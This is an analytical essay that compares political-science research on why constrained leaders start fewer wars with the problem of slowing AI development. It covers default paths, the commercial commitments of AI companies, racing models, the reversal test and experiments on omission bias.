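# Restraint as the Active Choice in AI Development

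## Why starting a war and slowing AI are opposite kinds of choice

Restraint in AI development means slowing or halting work on more capable AI models. A government can impose it by law, a company can adopt it alone, and rivals can agree to it. Political scientists who study war have spent decades on the similar question of which leaders take dangerous gambles and which hold back. One of their better-supported answers is that leaders start fewer conflicts when other people can remove them for failure.

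Slowing AI, however, means changing what is already happening, while refraining from war does not. Peace continues unless some government orders an attack. AI development needs no new government decision to carry on, because companies already have the staff, computing power and commercial reasons to build the next model. They will keep building unless someone with the power to slow the work chooses to do so. How far this contrast holds is a separate question, since someone inside a company still approves each training run.

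The *default* is what happens if nobody with the power to change it makes a new decision. *Initiation* is a deliberate departure from the default that creates a risk, such as starting a war. *Restraint* is limiting, delaying or stopping a risky activity. *Commission* means causing an outcome by acting, as when a president orders an invasion that ends in disaster. *Omission* means allowing an outcome by not acting, as when a president could have restricted a dangerous technology but did not, and it causes harm.

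An *audience* is a group able to reward or punish a decision-maker, such as voters, party elites or shareholders. An *institutional constraint* is a rule or body that can block, delay or punish a leader's decision. A party committee that can dismiss its leader is both. A legislature that refuses to authorise a war stops it beforehand, but voters who remove a president after a defeat can affect the decision to fight only if the president expected the punishment.

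### Which dictators start conflicts

Research on regimes and war long treated dictatorships as a single group to compare with democracies. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, the political scientist Jessica Weeks (2012) divided them into four types, based on whether a domestic audience could hold the leader to account and whether the people who mattered were civilians or military officers. In a "machine", such as China after Mao, civilian elites can remove the leader. In a "junta", such as Argentina in the early 1980s, military officers can. "Bosses" (civilians, such as Saddam Hussein) and "strongmen" (leaders with a military background) have no domestic audience that can hold them to account.

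Bosses and strongmen both head *personalist regimes*, autocracies where one leader controls the state and no group can reliably remove or restrain them. According to *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), such leaders keep control by running overlapping security forces that spy on everyone, reorganising institutions before rivals can settle into them, and giving important offices to relatives or people of little standing. A regime with a well-developed bureaucracy can still be personalist if one person dominates it, as in Stalin's Soviet Union.

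Weeks expanded her study into a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. Three political scientists reviewed it and she replied in a published exchange, which a fourth introduced (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*). Her data cover the second half of the twentieth century and build on a classification of autocracies by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. They contain 627 country-years of machines, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and 294 of juntas. Each observation is a "directed dyad-year", an ordered pair of countries in a given year, so Iraq's conduct towards Kuwait in 1990 and Kuwait's conduct towards Iraq that year are separate observations. For each one, Weeks recorded whether the first country initiated a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats of force as well as its use, and compared the rates across types of regime.

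Personalist leaders (bosses and strongmen) were the most likely to start disputes, strongmen especially. Juntas were less likely to do so, but both groups started disputes significantly more often than machines or democracies did. She found no difference between machines and democracies, so the absence of elections did not by itself make a country more aggressive.

Weeks argues that an audience restrains a leader only if it can punish the leader and is itself wary of using force. Machines meet both conditions. Juntas meet only the first, because officers can gain from war and arms build-ups and tend to doubt that diplomacy will work. In a 2018 interview, On Wisconsin's *Jessica Weeks*, she said that leaders of machines know the other top people in the regime could oust them if they start a war and it goes badly. Her book's findings on defeats fit this account. Personalist leaders were more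 likely to lose the wars they entered, yet far more likely than constrained leaders to stay in office afterwards.

Weeks acknowledges that personalist systems also tend to select leaders whose personal characteristics make them more likely to use force, so some of the difference may come from the leader and not from the missing audience. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, help somewhat to separate the two. Revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power whatever regime follows, but those that ended in personalist dictatorship were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that ended in other forms of government. This suggests that the lack of constraint has its own effect, although an unusually aggressive revolutionary may also be better at removing constraints.

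### Objections to the finding

The criticism that matters most for AI is about which way audiences push leaders. In the exchange published by Reiter and colleagues, Hein Goemans argued that the threat of removal can drive leaders into wars they would otherwise have avoided. A leader who already expects to lose office, and perhaps to face exile or prison, has little more to lose from defeat and much to gain from victory. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Goemans's example was General Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta into the Falklands War in 1982. On this reading, Galtieri feared that the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, would overthrow him if he did not act. That fear was reasonable given the region's history. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% left by irregular means, and 76% of those then suffered exile, prison or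 death.

Weeks replied that deposed leaders of juntas like Argentina's did not typically suffer severe punishment. Galtieri did go to prison, but only after democracy had returned, and for invading the islands. She also found no evidence that he thought the war hopeless, and noted that members of the junta had wanted it before they took power. She did not dispute that Galtieri's audience helped to push him towards war, as her own theory predicts for juntas. The disagreement is about whether he acted from desperation or from a preference he shared with his fellow officers.

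Democracies may not be exempt. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) presents a formal model in which democratic leaders generally avoid disputes but start them as a gamble to stay in office when their risk of removal rises. The model shows that this logic is coherent, but not that democratic leaders often behave this way.

In the exchange that Reiter and colleagues published, Alexander Downes raised a related problem, which is that some civilian leaders answer to soldiers. Under Japan's constitution of 1889, the armed forces could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing the army or navy minister, or by refusing to name one. In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army provoked a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, and the civilian government could not stop it. In a system like this, leaders risk removal for opposing the use of force. Downes thought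 that Weeks's typology left out such regimes. She answered that she classifies regimes by the audience leaders answer to, not by who holds the top office, which makes Japan a junta by 1937 despite its civilian prime minister. Her answer defends the classification but concedes the substance of his point, since accountability produced caution only where the people who could punish leaders preferred caution.

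Other objections concern the strength of the evidence. Alex Weisiger pointed out that the four types leave out many dictatorships. They exclude 1,475 country-years from new or unstable regimes and 1,446 from other stable ones, such as the Gulf monarchies and Iran after 1979, which together make up well over half of all non-democratic country-years. Some of these regimes could plausibly count as machines, and including them might change the result. He also noted that more than 60% of the machine country-years came from communist states, which may have been patient because their ideology held that history was on their side, rather than because of accountability. However, his preliminary check suggested that the finding came mainly from the non-communist machines. Weeks agreed that later researchers should test both possibilities.

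The findings about juntas are the weakest. Juntas fought only eight wars in the data, and imperial Japan fought four of them. Counting the Japanese wars as a single defeat, as Weeks does for Germany in the same period, makes the juntas' record look much like that of the personalist regimes.

Goemans also objected to the design, arguing that a country's regime type stays the same for years at a time and so cannot explain why its government went to war in one year and not another. He added that using every pair of countries in every year multiplies the observations and makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Weeks replied that the strongest known predictors of conflict, such as distance and trade, belong to pairs of countries, and that leaving them out would have biased the results. She granted that her theory explains differences between regimes but not changes within one.

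On balance, the contrast between personalist regimes and machines holds up against these objections better than the finer distinctions do. It describes averages, and it depends on audiences that dislike risky uses of force.

### Carrying the finding over to AI

Building nuclear weapons also departs from the default, because a programme is expensive, invites sanctions and, as Way and Weeks observe, needs the long-term assent of a leader's supporters. Personalist regimes are substantially more likely than others to attempt it. In the published version of *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) attribute this partly to weaker constraints and partly to the weapons' appeal to leaders who worry about their regime's security.

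Economic growth seems to follow the same pattern as wars and weapons programmes. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) found in *The Personalist Penalty* that institutionalised dictatorships grow about as fast as democracies, and that the slower growth of autocracies is concentrated in personalist regimes. The inference for AI would be that leaders who answer to others avoid risky ventures because they are held responsible for failure, and that building ever more capable AI is such a venture. These leaders would therefore take fewer risks with AI, and countries with stronger constraints would be safer places to develop it.

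The problem is the word "venture". Weeks's evidence is about risks that somebody has to start, but the inference applies it to a risk that continues by default. The table compares the two cases.

| | Starting a war | Slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Peace, or a dispute that stays short of war | Companies go on building more capable models |
| Active choice | A leader threatens or attacks another country | A government or company limits, delays or stops development |
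| Who must agree | The leader, and any body at home that can block the decision | Lawmakers and any body that can block a law; inside a company, its managers and those who can overrule them; for a joint slowdown, rivals too |
| What a blocked decision leaves in place | Peace | Continued development |

A "veto player" is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy, such as a legislature or a party committee. Any veto player can prevent the risk of a war by blocking it, but blocking a limit on AI leaves the existing risk in place, and that risk may grow as models improve.

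Doubt, like a veto, favors doing nothing. In Weeks's theory, as Goemans sets it out in the exchange published by Reiter and colleagues, leaders and their audiences weigh the benefits of winning a war against those of "continuing on a nonmilitary pathway", along with the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat and the chance of victory. A leader at peace who is unsure whether a war would succeed has a reason to do nothing, which at least avoids starting a war. A leader who is unsure whether a limit on AI would work, or whether rivals would match it, has a similar reason to do nothing, but then development continues. The cautious habits that kept machine regimes out of wars could leave an AI race running.

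Punishment is harder to carry over from war to AI than blocking is. If an audience judged leaders purely by results, an accountable leader would dread an AI disaster as much as a lost war of the same size, and would have good reason to slow development even though this takes a deliberate decision. The inference from war to AI would then partly hold. But if the audience mostly punished leaders for what they did and forgave much of what they allowed, the leader would have more to fear from the visible consequences of a slowdown, such as lost investment or a rival pulling ahead, than from a disaster they had failed to prevent. Galtieri's imprisonment for a war he started doesn't show how a country would treat a leader who let a disaster happen.

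Whether the war research offers any guidance on AI therefore depends on three questions. Do people blame a decision-maker less for allowing a harm than for causing an equal one? Do the audiences that matter in AI, including voters and investors, punish those who slow development more than those who let it continue? And do institutional constraints still reduce risk when the decision they can block is a slowdown?

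## What counts as the default in AI development

AI development continues by default partly because companies have already signed contracts to pay for it. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. Some of the leases run for 30 years. The total is only a rough guide to AI spending because the companies report these figures in different ways and some of the money is for other things.

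Such commitments also put pressure on the developers who rent the computing power. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has promised cloud providers at least $475 billion and must pay much of that however little computing it uses. Its revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, but many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A company in that position can't easily stop improving its models while its rivals improve theirs.

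Developers also employ people to build the next model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. Because the law generally permits what it does not forbid, a US company can train a more capable model without waiting for Congress to authorise it.

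### A state and a path

These pressures do not all lead to more capable models. A company with a 30-year lease on a data centre can use it to run the models it already has. The "status quo" in AI can mean that today's models stay in use or that models keep getting steadily more capable. A pause in training maintains the status quo only in the first sense.

Much of Anthropic's spending goes toward continuing AI development. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its current models to customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

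Governments can also disrupt the current state of AI without changing the path of development. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which stayed offline for nearly three weeks. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post from that month, contrasts the order with a pause on development, which would apply to the next model and take effect before its release. Anthropic's customers lost access to models they were using, but a company can keep training models it is not allowed to sell.

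Both sides of the argument about a pause can claim to be defending the status quo, which can mean either the current state of AI or its continued progress. Under a pause, a hospital that uses today's models would keep them, but an investor who bought shares expecting much better models would lose a great deal. The state of AI would still change somewhat, since people would keep finding new uses and misuses for existing models.

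### Who acts and who omits

The premise that AI development "goes on by default" is weakest inside the companies, where it risks treating the builders as bystanders. For each large training run, someone has to approve the budget, assign the chips and set the date, and could decide not to. Building AI is therefore an action by the company, even though a government that permits it is omitting to act.

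This objection is right about companies, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts most of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and that his company would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Company law also does not oblige Anthropic to build as fast as it can. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

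A company's own rules can determine whether building or stopping is easier. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, and that the February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Managers who want to stop at that point now have to make the case for it, whereas under the earlier policy, managers who wanted to continue would have had to break or change a rule.

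Unlike a company, a legislature can let development continue by passing nothing, and it needs a new law to slow it. Legislatures also work slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If a legislature waits a year for better evidence, the technology will be more capable by the time it votes.

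For a president, the default can change within days. Until June 12, the administration was allowing Anthropic to offer its two strongest models. Once it ordered their suspension, the models would stay offline unless someone lifted the order, so allowing them now required action. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected another such standoff within weeks. A president who has stopped a model at short notice will find it harder to present later inaction as non-involvement.

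Cloud providers are harder to classify. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments, by Kahn's figures. Once a provider has signed a contract, it supplies computing power without deciding anything new, and it would have to act deliberately to cut off the developer. But the contract may not bind it for long. PitchBook (2026), in research for investors, notes that Anthropic and the SpaceX division can each end their agreement on 90 days' notice. It estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A provider that signs a new contract or builds another data centre is acting, though the developer decides what to do with the chips.

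The default for each actor is therefore what would happen if that actor did nothing new and everyone else's conduct stayed the same. Models would keep improving if a legislature did nothing new, and usually if a president did nothing new, but a company's own next training run would not happen unless the company acted.

### Wars have momentum too

The contrast with war is also weak on the other side, because peace is the default only until the fighting starts. After that, armies keep fighting until someone orders them to stop, so ending a war is as deliberate as starting one. American troops spent almost twenty years in Afghanistan, and it took a presidential decision to bring them all home. AI development looks more like a war already under way than one a leader is considering. Weeks's findings are about who initiates disputes, and AI companies made the equivalent decision years ago.

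The comparison with an ongoing war is closer but still not exact. A war kills people and costs money every month, which gives a government reasons to end it. There is less pressure to stop AI development because it already brings in revenue and useful products, while its worst dangers lie in the future.

A government's position can also worsen during peace. If it sees a rival growing stronger, it may attack now because it expects worse odds later, which is known as preventive war. People who want to slow AI reason in a similar way when they point to a worsening trend to justify sacrifices today. Leaders can misjudge such trends, so the case for slowing AI needs good evidence about where AI development is heading.

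### Slowing down as an ordinary option

A departure from the default need not be extreme. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) used "slowing down" to mean anything from a general fall in funding to a halt on particular kinds of system until there was strong confidence that they were safe. Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it without much thought, while putting great effort into technical projects that looked no easier.

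Her main evidence was that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, out of concern for safety or ethics. She also argued that economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people.

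Grace offered the list as her own guesses, and some of the examples fit AI poorly. Covid vaccines had to pass trials before anyone could sell them, so caution was already the default. Early recombinant DNA researchers are a closer match because they organised a moratorium on their own experiments while the work was under way, but they did not have trillions of dollars committed to continuing it.

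Grace also questioned whether competition makes slowing down irrational. In one of her models, two players each choose whether to build AI, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If either builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. She found that when *p* is 50%, each player does best by copying the other.

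Under her payoffs, the better choice depends on the level of risk, *p*. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* on average and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only when *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better whenever *p* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, it is stable for both to build or for both to hold back, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects of the other. Below 45%, each player builds whatever the other does. At a risk of 10%, this leaves both with −2, whereas both would have 0 if they had agreed to hold back.

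The numbers are invented, as Grace stressed, and real developers disagree widely about the risk. But the model shows that a race can continue even when every participant would prefer that nobody raced.

### Is advanced AI inevitable?

Much of the resistance to slowing down comes from a belief that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. Grace traces a careful version of this belief to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture". Bostrom proposed that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could possibly provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. The conjecture gives no date, so it doesn't imply that nobody can control the current pace.

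In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January, Amodei called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". In November he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but still wanted companies to slow down. The two positions are consistent if powerful AI will inevitably arrive but its timing can change.

Critics reject even the weaker claim. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because emerging technologies follow money and regulation changes what is profitable. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, points to past restraint over biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.)

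In a reply to Sharpe, Carl Shulman argued more carefully that if the United States slowed down without a firm agreement, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less room for caution when it mattered most. But he also thought that both governments could stop their own companies from racing, so his objection to slowing down alone doesn't imply that nobody can slow down. Similarly, a company may be right that its own restraint would change little because someone else would build the technology anyway, but building it is still an action.

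### The cost of delay

Slowing down also harms people if it postpones cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. One of Grace's own examples shows that caution can do harm. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

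The case for delaying advanced AI depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. With about 8 billion people alive today, a year's delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of one percentage point. If it did nothing for safety, the delay would lead to 10 million deaths without saving anyone.

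For that reason, Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, he argues, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A delay would postpone only the benefits that need more capable models. Grace suggests that narrower systems could still do much for medicine, though she notes that others disagree.

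Matthew Barnett, also replying to Sharpe, treats the question as one of how fast to go. Drawing on a model by the economist Chad Jones, he describes the best pace as the one where the gain from going slightly faster equals the added risk of extinction. Barnett thinks that developers already weigh most of this, since a catastrophe would kill them too. But founders who stand to make billions may reasonably accept more risk than people who would share only in the general benefits. Under this reasoning, the current speed of AI development has no special weight.

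### Reversing the question

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect an unreasoned preference for things as they are. The paper was about enhancing human intelligence, but the test applies to anything that can go up or down. If people think that a change in one direction would be bad, and that a change in the opposite direction would be bad too, it is up to them to explain why the present level is better than either. The reason, quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*, is that only a few of the values a quantity could take can be "local optima", points from which any small change makes things worse. It would be surprising if the present value happened to be one. Bostrom and Ord allowed that people can often give the explanation.

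The test can be applied to the pace of AI by asking people who oppose slowing down whether they would like development to go faster. Those who would pass the test, because they are not attached to the present speed. The others must explain why the present speed is about right, which is difficult because it resulted from chip supply, investors' money and competition, and nobody chose it for safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, so anyone who thought the earlier speed was right and now defends the new one also has to explain why the right speed changed.

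Slowing down creates problems, such as broken contracts, that keeping the same pace avoids. A slowdown in one country may also change which country leads more than it changes the global pace.

The test is just as awkward for people who want a pause. If they think more capable models would be too dangerous, a critic can ask them whether the world should also give up some of its current models. Most would presumably say no, and must then explain why today's level of capability is the right place to stop. Their best answer is that people have experience with today's models but not with the next ones.

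That answer also suggests how strong the presumption in favour of a default should be. There is some presumption in favour of keeping a state that people have lived with, because they know roughly what it does and have made plans around it. This presumption is modest for today's models and much weaker for a path towards more capable ones, because each step on that path is new. Money already committed adds little to it. Breaking contracts has real costs, which should be counted in any comparison, but if spending created a presumption in its own favour, any industry could protect itself from regulation by spending early enough.

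Both people who want to slow AI with a particular measure and people who want to continue at the present speed should have to show that their choice would do more good than harm.

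## How people judge harm from acting and from letting things happen

Most people tend to judge harm that someone causes by acting more severely than equal harm that someone allows, which psychologists call *omission bias*. For example, Baron and Ritov (1994) note in *Reference points and omission bias* that the law made drug companies liable for harm from well-made, compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce vaccines. They also mention an argument against seeding hurricanes to weaken them, which is that even if seeding reduced the total damage, the altered storm would hurt different people, and the officials who ordered the seeding would be responsible.

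How much the bias would protect a leader who let an AI disaster happen depends on how strong it is and when it disappears.

### The early experiments

In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. According to Baron and Ritov's later summary, most people answered well below 9, and those reluctant to vaccinate tolerated about 5 on average, half the risk of the flu. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

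The reluctance shrank sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. People seem to find it hard to trade one set of victims for another. A slowdown in AI involves such a trade, because the patients who wait longer for a cure are mostly not the people whom the delay might save from a disaster. Missing information also made people more reluctant. According to the summary in a later reprint of *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, participants were even less willing to vaccinate if only children in a "risk group" could die from the vaccine and no test could identify those children, although the overall risk was the same.

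In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb questioned whether this research showed either an omission or a bias. Critics have argued that being asked to name a tolerable death rate is confusing, and that many parents have fixed beliefs about exposing a child to any risk of death.

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used simpler stories. In one, John, a club tennis player, is due to play the professional Ivan Lendl and knows that an ingredient in the house salad dressing will make Lendl ill. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Lendl orders it. Of 57 students, 37 rated silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or stays silent, and the police fine the wrong driver. In this case, 39 students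 judged silence less harshly than lying, and none judged it more harshly. Students who saw a difference rated it at an average of 27.6 points on a 100-point scale.

The students mostly explained their judgments in terms of causation. Among those who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causes, 22 of 26 said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing. Further experiments by Spranca and colleagues found that people also excuse an omission when the harm has another obvious cause, or would have happened even if the person had been absent. A government that lets AI development continue has both excuses, since companies build the models and a rival country might have built them anyway.

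But the bias rarely made people prefer the riskier option. In another experiment, 48 people rated decisions about an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. On a scale from −100 to 100, a physician's decision to treat averaged 53.4 and a decision to do nothing averaged −38.0. When the researchers swapped the two risks, doing nothing averaged 62.9 and treating averaged −51.5. Participants therefore rated inaction somewhat higher than treatment at the same risk. They favoured the riskier inaction in 19 of 144 comparisons and the riskier treatment in 3.

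### How large and how general the bias is

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the act with the omission directly. Those who read about a harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the person more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53.

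*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, found a similar average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen person judging the act would be harsher than one judging the omission about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. The meta-analysis found some sign of publication bias, meaning that journals may have been more likely to publish positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

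In most of this research, doing nothing also keeps things as they are, so a preference for inaction could simply be a preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with scenarios in which change would happen unless somebody acted. People still preferred inaction, even though it led to change, and reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action than to those that came from inaction.

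Of the early experiments, this is the closest to the AI case. It suggests that people could favour letting development continue even if they want the world to stay as it is. But Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments also found a separate attachment to the status quo. In AI, that attachment would lead people to favour keeping today's models and developing no new ones, which would counteract omission bias.

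Another possibility is that people favour whatever is normal. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov discuss evidence that some studies confused this preference with omission bias, and that people sometimes have the opposite bias, towards action. For a government, doing nothing is usually also the normal choice. But training the next model is an action, and it is also what people expect an AI company to do.

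### Omission as a way to avoid punishment

Leaders may also choose omissions because they expect others to be lenient about them. A 2011 experiment tested this with an online game played for real money. An "owner" started with a dollar, and a "taker" had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing. Both players were then worse off than if the taker had taken 90 cents. When nobody could punish them, 28% of takers let the time run out, and 51% did when a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from their earnings.

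Takers earned slightly more by letting the time run out than by taking the 90 cents. Third players deducted 20.8 cents on average for taking the 90 cents, which left the taker with about 69 cents, but only 14.4 cents for letting the time run out, which left about 71. In a second version that added an even split, omissions rose from 21% to 49% when punishment was possible. The leniency depended on the taker appearing passive. When takers could get the same 85 cents only by choosing it, third players deducted 29.9 cents on average, and 15% of the takers who faced punishment chose it.

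Onlookers judged taking the 90 cents to be worse than letting the time run out, but victims judged the two about equally wrong. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, onlookers gave taking the money an average of 5.5 and letting the time run out 4.3, while victims gave them 4.6 and 4.4. An AI disaster that harmed a large part of the population would leave few onlookers, so a leader who counted on leniency for having done nothing might not get it. The evidence on victims is mixed, though. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes another money game, in which recipients punished selfish choices less often when the selfish option was the status quo. The same paper reports no omission effect in how generous people chose to be.

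These games had one wrongdoer at a time. After an AI disaster, the public would judge both the company that built the system and the government that could have stopped it. Four experiments published in 2021, with 580 people in 123 groups, had a similar structure. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, which made a victim lose 120. Others could then press a green button, which cost them 40 but restored the victim's money. Afterwards, a bystander proposed fines for whoever had contributed to the loss, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal. Pressing red resembles releasing a profitable but dangerous model, and refusing to press green resembles declining to make a sacrifice to prevent the harm.

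In the version with two players on each side, all 23 groups proposed heavier fines for pressing red (4.17 on average) than for failing to press green (1.17). But many players punished omissions too. In an earlier version, 86 of the 179 people (48%) who had at least one chance to fine both kinds of player proposed at least once to fine someone for failing to press green.

Players' opinions about fairness correlated with these choices. About half (51%) thought it fairer to punish the harmful act, 30% thought punishing either was equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. The researchers estimated that players who saw no difference spent 0.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while those who most strongly favoured punishing the act spent 2.6 units more. The players may have formed these opinions afterwards to justify their choices. If the opinions came first,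 an audience that believes governments ought to prevent AI disasters would punish inaction much more than an audience without that belief.

### Duties, earlier failures and crises

A duty to protect the victim weakens omission bias. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, such as friend or stranger, superior or equal, in three experiments. Participants judged actively lying, for example, to be worse than deliberately withholding the truth. The difference was larger when the person's role carried little responsibility for the victim. On his web page *Moral Psychology*, Haidt makes the stronger claim that the difference "goes away" when the role requires someone to look out for the victim's interests. The 2022 meta-analysis also found some indication that responsibility matters,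 but it had too few studies to be conclusive.

Passing a decision to someone else may not remove responsibility for it. In *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018), 209 people each read one of several versions of a story about a manager and a technician whose company switches to a cheaper part. The part increased pollution in some versions and reduced it in others. Participants who read that pollution rose blamed the manager more than the technician, even when the manager had left the decision to the technician. The experiment compared roles rather than acts and omissions, but it suggests that a president with clear authority over AI safety could not avoid blame by leaving the decision to companies. One legislator among hundreds, whom nobody has put in charge of the problem, could probably avoid blame more easily.

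Whether people expect more regret from action or inaction can depend on earlier outcomes. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) reports four experiments that varied what had happened before a decision. Participants expected more regret from people who acted when earlier outcomes were good or not mentioned, but more from people who did nothing when earlier outcomes were bad. A government that did nothing about AI after a serious accident would be an example of this last case.

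People judge regret and blame differently, however. When Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and witness stories, participants blamed harmful acts more than harmful inaction, but expected those who had done nothing to feel slightly more regret. The experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues therefore support only a cautious prediction that an accident would make continued inaction look stranger and harder to defend.

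Political scientists who study how voters judge officials after floods, heat waves and bridge collapses also report that the public prefers action to inaction in a crisis. This preference may do little to help people who want to slow AI. It appears once the public can see a problem, and by then it may be too late to prevent the worst harm. Also, if the public thinks the crisis is a rival country's lead in AI, leaders may show they are acting by paying for faster development.

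### A worked example

Suppose an audience gives harm from acting a weight of 1 and harm from standing by a weight of *w*. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A leader who cares only about avoiding blame will act when *w* times the expected harm of standing by is greater than the expected harm of acting. If *w* is 0.5, the leader will act only when the expected harm of standing by is more than twice the expected harm of acting.

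Suppose attacking a growing rival would do 100 units of expected harm, while keeping the peace would do 150 because the rival may attack later. The leader expects 100 units of blame for attacking and 75 for waiting, so he or she keeps the peace. Now suppose slowing AI development would do 100 units of harm and letting it continue would do 150. The leader again expects less blame for doing nothing, but here doing nothing lets development continue.

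In both cases, the leader avoids blame by choosing the more harmful option. The rule still has some value because it also prevents wars and slowdowns based on mistaken forecasts.

The result for AI changes if the audience sees the choices differently. The harms in the table stay the same, at 100 units for slowing or stopping and 150 for continuing.

| How the audience sees the choice | Blame for slowing or stopping | Blame for continuing | Choice that brings less blame |
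|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing is an act; continuing is an omission with a weight of 0.5 | 100 | 75 | Continue |
| The same, but a duty to protect raises the weight of the omission to 0.9 | 100 | 135 | Slow down |
| Both are acts | 100 | 150 | Slow down |
| Training a model is an act; not training it is an omission with a weight of 0.5 | 50 | 150 | Stop |

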